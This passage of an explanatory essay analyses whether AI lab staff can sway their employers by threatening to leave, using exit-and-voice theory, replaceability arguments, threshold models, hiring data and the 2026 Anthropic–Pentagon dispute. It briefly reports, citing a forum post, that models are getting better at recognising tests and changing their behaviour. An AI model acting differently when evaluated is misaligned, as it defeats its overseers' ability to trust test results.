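# Whether job prospects and reputation can shape AI lab staff's decisions to leave or stay

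## The staff, their employers and the choice between leaving and staying

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division. They pay their technical staff very well and try hard to recruit from one another. Some of those staff object to things their employers do, such as selling models to the armed forces or releasing them with less testing than a safety researcher would like. An employee who objects has to weigh the objection against their career, including what other jobs are available, how much money they would give up by leaving, and what colleagues and future employers would think. The employer has to decide how much it minds losing them.

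### Who works at the labs

The labs have grown quickly. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which cites the company's stock-market filing. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees*. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division are part of much larger companies, which makes their staff numbers hard to compare with those of the other two.

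Technical staff make up 56% of Anthropic's workforce, down from 61% a year earlier, because sales, finance and recruitment have grown faster. These figures come from a study of the company's employment records, summarised in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. If the share was the same in September, Anthropic had roughly 3,000 technical employees that month.

A very small number of AI lab staff are star researchers, whose moves make the news. In June 2026 two left Google within days of each other. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind nearly all large language models), went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Google's shares then fell as much as 7% in a day, according to Semafor's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI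 talent*.

Most technical staff are engineers who are little known outside their company. They write the code, train the models and turn them into products. Their bargaining power depends on how fully and how quickly their employer could replace them, and AI may be making them easier to replace. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* describes an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's managers, in which about one in three in machine learning and one in five in software engineering said AI had led them to cut back on hiring. So far the change has mainly affected beginners. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9% while total technical hiring grew, so experienced engineers may not have lost much bargaining power yet.

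Safety and policy staff study how models could cause harm, test them before release, write the rules for their use and deal with governments. Their jobs are less secure than engineers' because a company can reorganise their work without interrupting a product. In late July 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and split responsibility for assessing risks among senior staff in existing groups, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *רגע לפני הנפקת הענק*. A resignation from such a team probably reduces the employer's output less than an engineer's would, but causes more embarrassment.

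The labs compete for technical staff because they believe that a few people can make a large difference to the product. According to Fortune (2026), the outcome affects how quickly a lab improves its models, whether it turns research into products, and how credibly it can recruit the next group of researchers. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) observes that one major exit can set off others, just as one or two important hires can attract more. Pay is correspondingly high. Fortune (2025) reported that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year by mid-2025, and the company reportedly offered bonuses of over $2 million, plus $20 million or more in shares, to keep people from joining a rival start-up. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on personnel across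 its whole workforce in one recent quarter, nearly two-thirds of it in shares.

The market may overrate famous researchers. Semafor's commentary on the Google departures argued that such exits are often a bigger problem for public relations than for operations, and that the next breakthroughs are more likely to come from brilliant new graduates than from an executive whose discoveries are years old. Google also said that a few departures would not alter its course, though it had an interest in saying so. If the commentary is right, a famous researcher's threat to leave still has force, but more because the departure would worry investors and recruits than because research would go undone.

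Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that researchers care about access to computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to follow their own technical approach, as well as money. Some worry that their expertise will command a premium only until AI systems do more of the research. That worry could be a reason to use their influence now, or to keep quiet and collect their shares.

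### Exit, voice and silence

An employee who thinks a new contract is wrong can leave quietly, leave and say why, stay and protest, or stay and say nothing. Presumably, most people stay and say nothing about most decisions they dislike.

The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit means leaving an organisation one disagrees with, and voice means trying to change it from within by complaint, petition or protest. Hirschman applied the terms to customers and citizens as well as employees. The two can overlap, as when someone resigns publicly in protest. A complaint also carries more weight when the employer suspects that the person making it might leave.

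In early 2026, OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware and robotics work, resigned, citing the contract. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI spoke out instead, signing an open letter that urged their own leaders to refuse certain military and surveillance uses. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) describes the resignation and the letter, along with a court brief from more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

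Employees who stay have few formal ways to influence their employer's decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, provides for a special class of stock for employees other than the co-founders, which carries votes only on "certain limited matters" and has no economic rights. A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder business. An independent trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board.

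Job prospects and reputation can influence a lab through its staff only if they change what employees do and those actions change what the lab does. Each step needs its own evidence. An engineer with several job offers may find it easy to resign on principle, but the lab may fill the post within weeks. A researcher whose exit would alarm investors has leverage over the lab's decisions but may not want to use it.

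Even if staff persuade a company to stop working on a project, the project may continue. After staff protests in 2018, Google declined to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Nolan notes that Amazon and Microsoft took over the work.

### The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Many of the recent resignations and petitions grew out of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's Claude was the first model the military integrated into its most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. In talks over a revised contract, the Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, a condition usually known as "any lawful use" terms.

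Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses of its AI: mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons, which kill without human involvement. Defense officials replied that they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or rush autonomous weapons into use. They mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security.

In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday the 27th to agree. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply its products. They also threatened to name Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would cut off its sales to the Pentagon and the Pentagon's suppliers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline.

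The talks collapsed, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly announced the designation on the day of the deadline. He issued the formal determination only on 3 March. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials later cited that order of events as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. The administration also cancelled Anthropic's government contracts. It had previously applied the designation only to foreign companies.

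Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, although Axios reported that few saw its model as a full substitute for Claude. OpenAI's position is less clear. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on the eve of the deadline that he shared Anthropic's two limits. He said he would seek a contract that excluded uses that were unlawful or "unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons.

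OpenAI had a deal within hours of the collapse, and Nolan wrote that the company seemed to have agreed to terms that Anthropic had rejected. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Google later agreed to a contract for classified use of its Gemini models. So a lab that refuses a military contract, whether or not its staff pushed it to, cannot assume that the work will stop.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits in March because the government had relied on two statutes. The cases have gone opposite ways. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a section of the military code. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

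On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour. The majority relied on the government's evidence that Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The government did not have to show hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported her view that the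 law does not treat a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions as a risk of this kind.

The courts also disagree about motive. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised it. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority saw no causal link between the criticism and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations.

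Both rulings stand for now. The second designation is enough to cause trouble, because contractors whose agreements include the 2018 act's restrictions may have to report where they use Claude on government work, and stop using it there if the Pentagon tells them to. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). No decision had been reported by 5 December.

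Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But on 19 November it listed on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a public offering, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Executives at other labs who face a similar Pentagon demand and a staff petition against it now have some idea of what refusing might cost.

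### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether staff can influence such decisions is plentiful but uneven. Economic theory predicts who should leave and who should bargain, but the answer often depends on facts that outsiders rarely see, such as how replaceable someone is. Data on job moves cover many people but contain little about why they moved. Fortune, using figures from Zeki Data, reported that Google DeepMind went from about 12 arrivals per departure among research and advanced-engineering staff in mid-2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026, but such a ratio also falls when a company hires less. Public profiles are unreliable too: TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* mentions two engineers who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without updating theirs. Average pay figures mix salaries with taxes, benefits and shares, and hide the gap between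 star employees and everyone else. Contracts and statutes show what an employer could enforce, which may be more than it ever does. Experiments and surveys can isolate the effect of an employer's ethics on job choice, but people may respond differently to a real job offer than to a hypothetical one, and the respondents may be very different from lab researchers. People who resign publicly explain why, sometimes at length, but those who consider resigning and stay leave no record. Protests are well documented but few, and a company that changes course after a petition may have had other reasons.

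## What economic theory predicts about leaving and bargaining

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* begins with the Nigerian railways, whose service stayed bad even after lorries took much of their long-distance freight. Most economists would have expected the competition to force the railways to improve. Hirschman argued that the lorries gave the most dissatisfied customers, who would have complained the loudest, somewhere else to go. Managers therefore heard fewer complaints, and they hardly felt the loss of trade because the state covered the lost revenue.

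Complaints carry more weight when people can leave, but if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman saw this in American public schools, where the parents who cared most about education were the first to move their children to private ones. In Hirschman's account, loyalty is an attachment that makes people put off leaving. It gives complaints time to work, and it helps most when members could leave but are reluctant to.

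### When the most worried staff leave first

At a frontier lab, the people most likely to object to a hasty release are also the most likely to resign over it. Suppose 20 researchers at a lab would object in writing, and 12 of them leave after the first bad decision, so that only eight remain to object to the next one. Their replacements knew about the decision and applied anyway, so they are probably less inclined to protest.

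The loss of internal critics matters less if they join a more cautious rival, which they strengthen, or a regulator, where they can press the lab from outside. It matters more if the lab barely notices the lost work, as the railways barely noticed the lost freight. This could be true of a lab with plenty of investors' money and many applicants.

Hirschman at first treated voice as a chore that people keep to a minimum. In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he wrote that the American protests after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings had reminded him that people sometimes find voice fulfilling in itself. A prediction based only on the drawbacks of signing a letter may therefore underestimate how many staff will sign one on an issue they feel strongly about.

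### The employee's decision

An employee who objects to a decision does better by leaving if

**outside option + relief > pay and shares forfeited + pay lost between jobs + standing lost**

Here the outside option is what the employee's best alternative job would pay over some period, such as two years. Relief is the sum the employee would give up to be free of the work they object to. It corresponds to a compensating differential, the extra pay a job must offer to make up for something workers dislike about it. Standing lost is the future earnings the employee would lose if other employers saw them as difficult for leaving. It could be negative, meaning the employee's earnings would rise, since some employers may admire a principled resignation.

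The figures below are invented, and cover two years.

| | Ordinary engineer | Star researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and shares forfeited | $1.2 million | $20 million |
| Outside option | $1 million | $19 million |
| Pay lost between jobs | $125,000 | none |
| Standing lost | $75,000 | none |
| Relief must exceed | $400,000 | $1 million |

The star would give up $1 million by leaving and the engineer $400,000, so the star needs a stronger objection, measured in dollars, to leave. But the star's loss is only 5% of what they would earn by staying, while the engineer's is a third, so the star needs a much weaker objection relative to pay. Someone who is already rich may also find it easier to give up money for a principle.

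How much relief an employee gets from leaving objectionable work depends on where they go. An engineer who leaves Google over military work and joins OpenAI probably gains none, because OpenAI also has a Pentagon contract. Most employers that can match a frontier lab's pay are other frontier labs, so the best-paid outside option may involve the same objectionable work. A university or a non-profit could offer more relief but much less money.

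An employer can also keep people by raising the amount they would forfeit if they left, without changing the policy they dislike. Garrison Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* quotes a New York Times account of DeepMind's founders trying to break away from Google in 2017, when they were worried about what Google would do with their inventions. Google increased the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, warns that such "golden handcuffs" lead some people to stay at AI companies longer than they think they should.

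### The employer's decision

The employer has a different calculation. It does better by giving way if

**departures the decision would cause × cost of replacing each person > value of the decision + cost of refusing the customer**

The left-hand side should count only departures that a concession would prevent. If a rival has offered a star employee twice the money, the employee may leave even if the lab drops the contract, and in that case dropping it would gain the lab nothing.

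Suppose a military contract would bring a lab $160 million in profit, and refusing it would cost the lab another $80 million in lost business from the same customer. To make refusal worthwhile, staff would have to threaten the lab with a loss of more than $240 million. Suppose also that replacing an ordinary engineer costs $1 million, including recruitment, a signing bonus and the work left undone, and that replacing a star costs $50 million because a line of research stalls and investors become nervous. These figures are again invented, and real replacement costs are hard to observe.

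| | 100 ordinary engineers | 10 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if one in five leaves | $20 million | $100 million |
| Cost if all leave | $100 million | $500 million |
| Departures needed to exceed $240 million | 241 | 5 |

On these figures, the engineers fail even if every one of them resigns, while half the stars are enough.

The result depends on the assumptions. If Semafor's commentator was right that the market overrates famous researchers, and a star costs $20 million to replace, losing all ten costs only $200 million and the lab keeps the contract. The engineers have more leverage if they leave together. A lab can cover for one missing engineer, but if 100 leave in the same month, it also loses the people who would have trained their replacements. Axios reports that frequent departures interrupt projects, unsettle the remaining staff and leave companies paying repeatedly to recruit from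 the same small circle. At $3 million each, 100 simultaneous resignations would cost $300 million, and the lab should give up the contract.

Refusing the customer can cost a lab more than losing staff. Anthropic estimated the cost of its exclusion from government work in the billions of dollars. If a lab expected to lose $2 billion by refusing, it would do better to sign even if all 110 people in the example resigned, at the original replacement costs. A government that punishes one company for refusing therefore weakens the bargaining position of staff at other companies.

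A lab can also compromise with its staff. Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, models Hirschman's argument as a game in which leaders can prevent a costly exit by choosing a suitable policy. Voice is costly too, but it gives members a share of what is gained by avoiding the exit. In the example, replacing the two stars would cost the lab $100 million, so it will not cancel a decision worth $240 million just to keep them. But it might accept narrower contract wording that costs it $60 million, if that is enough to keep them, because this is $40 million less than replacing them. On this reasoning, staff pressure should change the wording of contracts more often than it gets them cancelled.

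Some concessions require even less of a lab. According to Lovely, the demands behind a union vote by British staff at Google DeepMind included an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. Such a right would let objectors avoid the work without leaving. It could also reduce their leverage, because fewer of them would resign and other people would carry out a contract they objected to.

The same staff were considering "research strikes", holding back work likely to improve Google's main AI products while continuing with minor updates. Strikers keep their pay and shares as long as nobody notices, and the employer loses output without having a vacancy to fill. But a secret slowdown doesn't pressure managers to change a decision until they learn the reason for it.

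Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that AI lab staff may be the most powerful workforce in modern history, and that a small number of committed employees can influence development because creating anything new requires many people. Such influence is plausible for a project that only a few people know how to finish, but less so for a sales contract that uses a model the company has already built.

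### Why staff wait for one another

An engineer who resigns alone over a contract may look difficult to the next employer, but one who resigns with 79 colleagues probably will not. Each person's risk therefore depends on how many others resign, which gives everyone a reason to wait for others to go first.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models such situations by giving each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he also applied the idea to strikes, and expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. At a lab, an engineer whose visa depends on the job would presumably have a higher threshold than a researcher with several offers.

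In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 acts alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 have acted. If the only difference were that the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would act, nobody would be willing to be second, and the protest would end with one participant.

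Granovetter's general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the proportion of people who have acted by time t and F(x) is the proportion whose threshold is x or less. The process stops when F(r) = r. He also considered groups whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, only about four people in 100 end up acting. If it is 13, nearly everyone does, because the slightly wider spread of thresholds means a few more people are willing to act early.

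A petition with three signatures is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the staff are content. Many signatures could also lead a reader to overestimate discontent. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) examined conditions in which groups act even when their members have little interest in the outcome. They also found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes cascades less sensitive to small changes in the group, presumably because someone who signs on impulse can keep a cascade going when it would otherwise have stopped.

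Thresholds also vary with the issue. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, observes that mass surveillance and autonomous weapons gave staff at Google and OpenAI a fairly clear moral question to unite around. It predicts that nobody will organise a cross-company petition about how to test models for deception. If that prediction is right, collective pressure will be weakest on the technical decisions that safety researchers often care about most.

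A conditional pledge can help people who are each waiting for others to act. Each signer promises to act, by resigning for example, only if at least 50 people sign. Anyone with a threshold of 49 or less can sign safely, because the pledge takes effect only if at least 49 others will act too. In the group where the protest stopped at one person, exactly 50 people have thresholds that low, so they all sign and the pledge takes effect. Fifty participants are enough for the person with threshold 50 to join, and the rest then follow one by one. A pledge that required only three signatures would also have worked, because it would have carried the protest past the point where it stopped. In the bell-curve group with a standard deviation of 12, about 98 people could safely sign the 50-person pledge, compared with the four who would act without it.

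Real pledges are harder to arrange. Someone the signers trust has to keep the names secret until the pledge takes effect, or signing itself becomes risky. People can back out afterwards, and an employer who hears of the plan can offer a few of them raises. A high trigger protects the signers better but is harder to reach. Some people will also be happy to let their colleagues take the risk while they share the benefit, which the simple threshold model leaves out.

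Ten star employees can avoid most of this by talking to one another. The Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner similarly tried to win over a few senior people at Google. A small group is easier to organise, but the employer can also buy off each member more easily.

### Whether someone else would do the work anyway

Many people who consider resigning conclude that it would make no difference because the lab would hire someone else. MacAskill (2014) gives an academic version of this replaceability argument in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, where he defends taking lucrative jobs in order to give money away. He argues that the ethics of choosing a career usually depends most on the difference one makes compared with what would have happened otherwise.

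The argument against leaving is strongest for an ordinary engineer at a popular lab, where many people have applied for the job and the next candidate is nearly as good. An engineer who quits over a military contract is replaced by someone who does not mind it. The engineer gives up a great deal of money, and the lab loses a critic and becomes slightly less scrupulous. If the whole lab withdrew, a competitor would take over the work, as Amazon and Microsoft did after Google left Project Maven.

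80,000 Hours once promoted this reasoning and used it as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs, but later apologised for presenting it too simply. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that the argument only shows that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks. How much smaller is usually unknown. If half the harm would have happened anyway, the other half may still be substantial.

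A replacement is probably often slower or worse, because the employer may find nobody suitable at the same salary, and the person it chose first was probably better than the runner-up. If a lab takes six months to fill a post and the newcomer then does 90% as much work, the lab loses about a third of the original engineer's output over two years. The charity's guide to AI companies adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is a substantial bottleneck for the labs.

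Kuhn also argues in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some firms, such as the trading company Jane Street, hire every qualified applicant they can find instead of filling a fixed number of posts. When someone leaves such a firm, it has no spare candidate to replace them, because it would already have hired any it found. Anthropic, which grew more than fivefold in under two years, may have been hiring roughly this way. The argument is weaker where a budget or a shortage of computing power limits team size.

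The effect of leaving also depends on where the replacement comes from. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) criticises the usual practice of comparing an employee only with their replacement, because the replacement leaves another job open, someone else fills that one, and so on. If a lab replaces a departing engineer with someone from a rival lab, the industry as a whole has lost a worker. If it recruits from a safety non-profit, part of the loss falls on people trying to reduce harm from AI.

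These replies give safety staff a reason to hesitate before resigning. If the best candidate for a job testing dangerous models leaves it, the lab will test them less well. A keen but less scrupulous successor could do more damage in that job than in an ordinary engineering one. So the same reasoning can support resigning for someone who makes models more powerful and staying for someone who tests them.

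Some objections to harmful work do not depend on consequences. 80,000 Hours gives the example that shooting someone is wrong even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. MacAskill also considers objections based on harm and on integrity. An engineer who holds such a view can accept that resigning will change nothing and still refuse to do the work, so an employer would find their threat to leave unusually credible.

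A public resignation also gives outsiders information. People outside a lab cannot easily tell whether its safety testing is adequate. If someone who knows gives up $400,000 to say that it is not, outsiders may reasonably take the claim seriously, since few people would give up that much to make a trivial complaint. A researcher who criticises the lab while moving to a better-paid job provides weaker evidence. The effect on outsiders also harms the lab. Hiring a successor quickly does not undo that harm, so it is part of what the lab loses when someone resigns publicly.

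The hardest part of the argument to answer is that another company will take the work. Lovely replies that staff at rival labs also have leverage and that examples and precedents are powerful. But Anthropic's example did not stop OpenAI from signing with the Pentagon. If one company refuses, that may still delay the customer or leave it with a worse model. Staff would need to succeed at every lab that could do the work to stop it altogether.

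### Whether automation will weaken the staff

Lovely argues that the bargaining power of AI staff is near its peak. If AI systems become able to do all the research and engineering needed to improve AI, companies will be able to replace their most expensive workers with computer chips. Researchers would then lose their leverage before most other people do. In May 2026, he noted growing talk that this could happen within the year, but he expected it to take longer.

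*AI safety has 12 months left* expects safety researchers to lose their leverage sooner. It argues that a threat to leave works only if leaving creates a problem the lab cannot solve another way, and guesses that safety talent will stay scarce for only another 12 to 18 months. Yet it also argues that labs cannot fully automate safety research, partly because models are getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour. If so, human safety researchers will remain hard to replace, but this will give them leverage only if the lab badly wants their work, which the post doubts.

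One commenter on the post suggested that labs may fund safety research mainly to keep their star capabilities researchers, who make models more powerful, happy. In that case, safety staff have little leverage of their own to lose. What leverage they have comes from capabilities colleagues who care about safety, and it would depend on how long those colleagues stayed hard to replace.

The decline need not be steady. In *AI and the Research Team*, the economist Johan Fourie models two opposing effects of AI on research team size. AI makes research cheaper, so a laboratory does more of it and needs more people. AI also takes over tasks that people can specify precisely, so each piece of research needs less human work. In the model, team size has at most one peak as AI improves. For teams whose work AI could eventually do in full, the peak typically comes when automation is nearly complete.

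Team size is an imperfect guide to leverage, since a bigger team may have more people who can cover for a leaver. But the cost of replacing an engineer could similarly rise and then fall. That cost is roughly the value of a day's work multiplied by the number of days needed to replace the person. The engineer in the earlier example might produce $5,000 a day and take 200 days to replace, for a cost of $1 million. The same engineer might produce $20,000 a day by directing a team of AI agents, while better tools cut the replacement time to 100 days. The cost would then double to $2 million. If AI could later take over the whole job in five days, replacing an engineer who produced $50,000 a day would cost only $250,000.

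Anthropic has shifted away from hiring beginners, which suggests that experienced engineers may be closer to the doubling in this example and juniors closer to the fall. However, hiring is only indirect evidence of how much a lab would lose if someone left.

Staff may also weaken one another's bargaining position as they help to automate their own jobs. An article from Harvard's D3 research institute describes this problem for workers whose recorded knowledge could train an AI system. If one worker's records can substitute for another's, each worker who sells their records strengthens the firm's position against the rest. When workers bargain jointly, they no longer compete in this way. At a lab, the equivalent would be for engineers to agree terms together before their code and working notes have been used to train a model that can replace them.

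## How easily lab researchers find other work

How often lab staff change jobs, and where they go, gives some indication of what other work they could find. Two firms track these moves using large numbers of public career profiles. Their figures suggest that experienced researchers and engineers can move between labs fairly easily, but there is much less information about people who want to leave frontier AI altogether.

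### Counting the moves

In August 2026 the British firm Zeki Data compiled public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes the results. The sample includes research scientists, machine-learning engineers and people with the title "member of technical staff". It excludes managers, executives, interns and non-technical employees, so it leaves out policy teams and any safety researchers without a technical title.

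Zeki compared the number of people who joined each lab with the number who left. SignalFire (2025), an American venture capital firm, had earlier measured retention by looking at people who had joined a company at least two years before and calculating how many were still there at the end of their second year.

| Company | Hires per departure | Still there after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% |
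| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |

Meta's retention figure is for the whole company, because LinkedIn does not list its AI division separately. DeepMind's ratio comes from a later period than the others, and it had been about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind used to boast that nobody ever left.

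Hires per departure is a poor measure of how likely a lab's staff are to leave, because the ratio rises when the lab grows quickly. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them in a year. If one hires 2,200 people and the other hires 200, their ratios are 22 and 2, although their staff were equally likely to leave.

A rough correction is possible. If a lab makes k hires per departure and its staff grows by g per cent in a year, then for every 100 people it had at the start of the year

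**departures = g ÷ (k − 1)**

Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year. Dividing that by the company's 2025 ratio of 21 gives about seven departures per 100 people. OpenAI's staff has grown by about 97% a year, and dividing by its ratio of 4.7 gives about 21 departures per 100. These estimates are rough because the growth rates appear to be averages over several years, while the ratios cover only 2025. But SignalFire's figures show a similar pattern. A company that keeps 80% of its recruits for two years loses about 11% of them a year, and one that keeps 67% loses about 18%.

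For comparison, SignalFire (2026) put attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9%. Lab staff may leave somewhat more often than engineers at big companies, though the difference is smaller than news coverage might suggest. Part of the difference could come from comparing recent recruits with whole workforces, because recruits are usually more likely to leave than people who have stayed for years.

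SignalFire's retention figures for the labs are getting old, since they cover 2023 and 2024 and the firm's 2026 report included no new ones. Anthropic's workforce has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024, so more than four in five of its current employees joined after the period SignalFire studied. Someone who joined a little-known start-up in 2022 may have felt more attached to its mission than someone who joined shortly before it went public.

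Both firms found that Anthropic attracted people from its rivals. SignalFire reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to one. If these ratios compare numbers of moves, the size of the labs explains some of the difference. If one lab had four times as many engineers as another, and everyone at both was equally likely to switch, four times as many people would move from the larger lab to the smaller one as the other way.

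Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's study, 60% went to three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Some of the rest went to start-ups.

Zeki also reported that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text. Specialists in these areas made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. But the two groups differ in size. If DeepMind hired two people for each one it lost, it would have lost about 19 specialists and gained about 31 for every 100 people who left. The lab may be losing some of its best-known specialists, but the percentages don't show that it has fewer specialists overall.

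Unhappy researchers in Europe seem to have more choice of employer than they used to. DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki recorded across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. The French company Mistral AI and Anthropic gained the most share. A London researcher who dislikes a decision at DeepMind now has several comparable employers nearby, compared with few in 2022.

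Both firms benefit commercially if clients believe that talent is scarce and mobile. Zeki Research, as the company has also called itself, sells governments, companies and foundations information on where talented people are, what motivates them and how to retain them. SignalFire invests in AI companies and uses its database to help them recruit. These interests may affect which figures the firms publish, though they don't make the figures wrong.

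Public profiles can mislead even when people keep them up to date. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that some DeepMind researchers have noncompetes that keep them from working for rivals for six to twelve months on full pay. A profile could therefore show someone as employed there long after they had stopped work. Moves within a company are even harder to see. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original AlphaFold2 paper over the previous year, many of them to its commercial Gemini models. An employee who asks for a transfer to avoid a military project would probably leave no public trace.

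### Why people change labs

The datasets record where people went but not why. If one researcher leaves Google over a military contract and another leaves for more valuable shares, and both join Anthropic, the two moves look identical. A high rate of movement is therefore not evidence that many people leave on principle.

The motives people described to reporters are mostly unrelated to military work or safety. Three current and two former DeepMind employees gave Fortune several reasons for the recent departures, including large cash offers, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race and shares in companies about to go public. Five people are a small sample, but they described motives one would expect in any competitive industry.

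Changes to the work itself also mattered. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki, noted that DeepMind's difficulties coincided with tighter rules on publishing research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, well before Google agreed to classified use of Gemini, that the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and were suddenly asked to build products. The freedom to publish is partly a matter of reputation for researchers, because their papers show other employers what they can do.

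According to Podmoskovye Segodnya's *ИИ-гиганты теряют сотрудников*, the Financial Times counted more than ten leading specialists who had resigned in two years over how much priority their employers gave to safety. The true number is probably higher, since people can leave over safety without saying so. But even 100 such resignations would equal less than 0.5% of the people in Zeki's sample.

Researchers can also leave because they think their employer is moving too slowly. Noam Shazeer first left Google in 2021 because it would not release a chatbot he had helped to develop, according to TMTPost's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). A lab that worries about losing its best people may therefore feel as much pressure to release models quickly as to release them carefully.

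A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was concerned about recruits coming for the money rather than the mission. Anthropic reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless (Fortune, 2026). Applicants can guess the preferred answer, so the question may not reveal much. If it does work, it would select people who care less about their shares and so are more willing to resign over a safety failure. It might also select people who trust the company to make such decisions properly, and they may be slower to object.

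### The contest for well-known researchers

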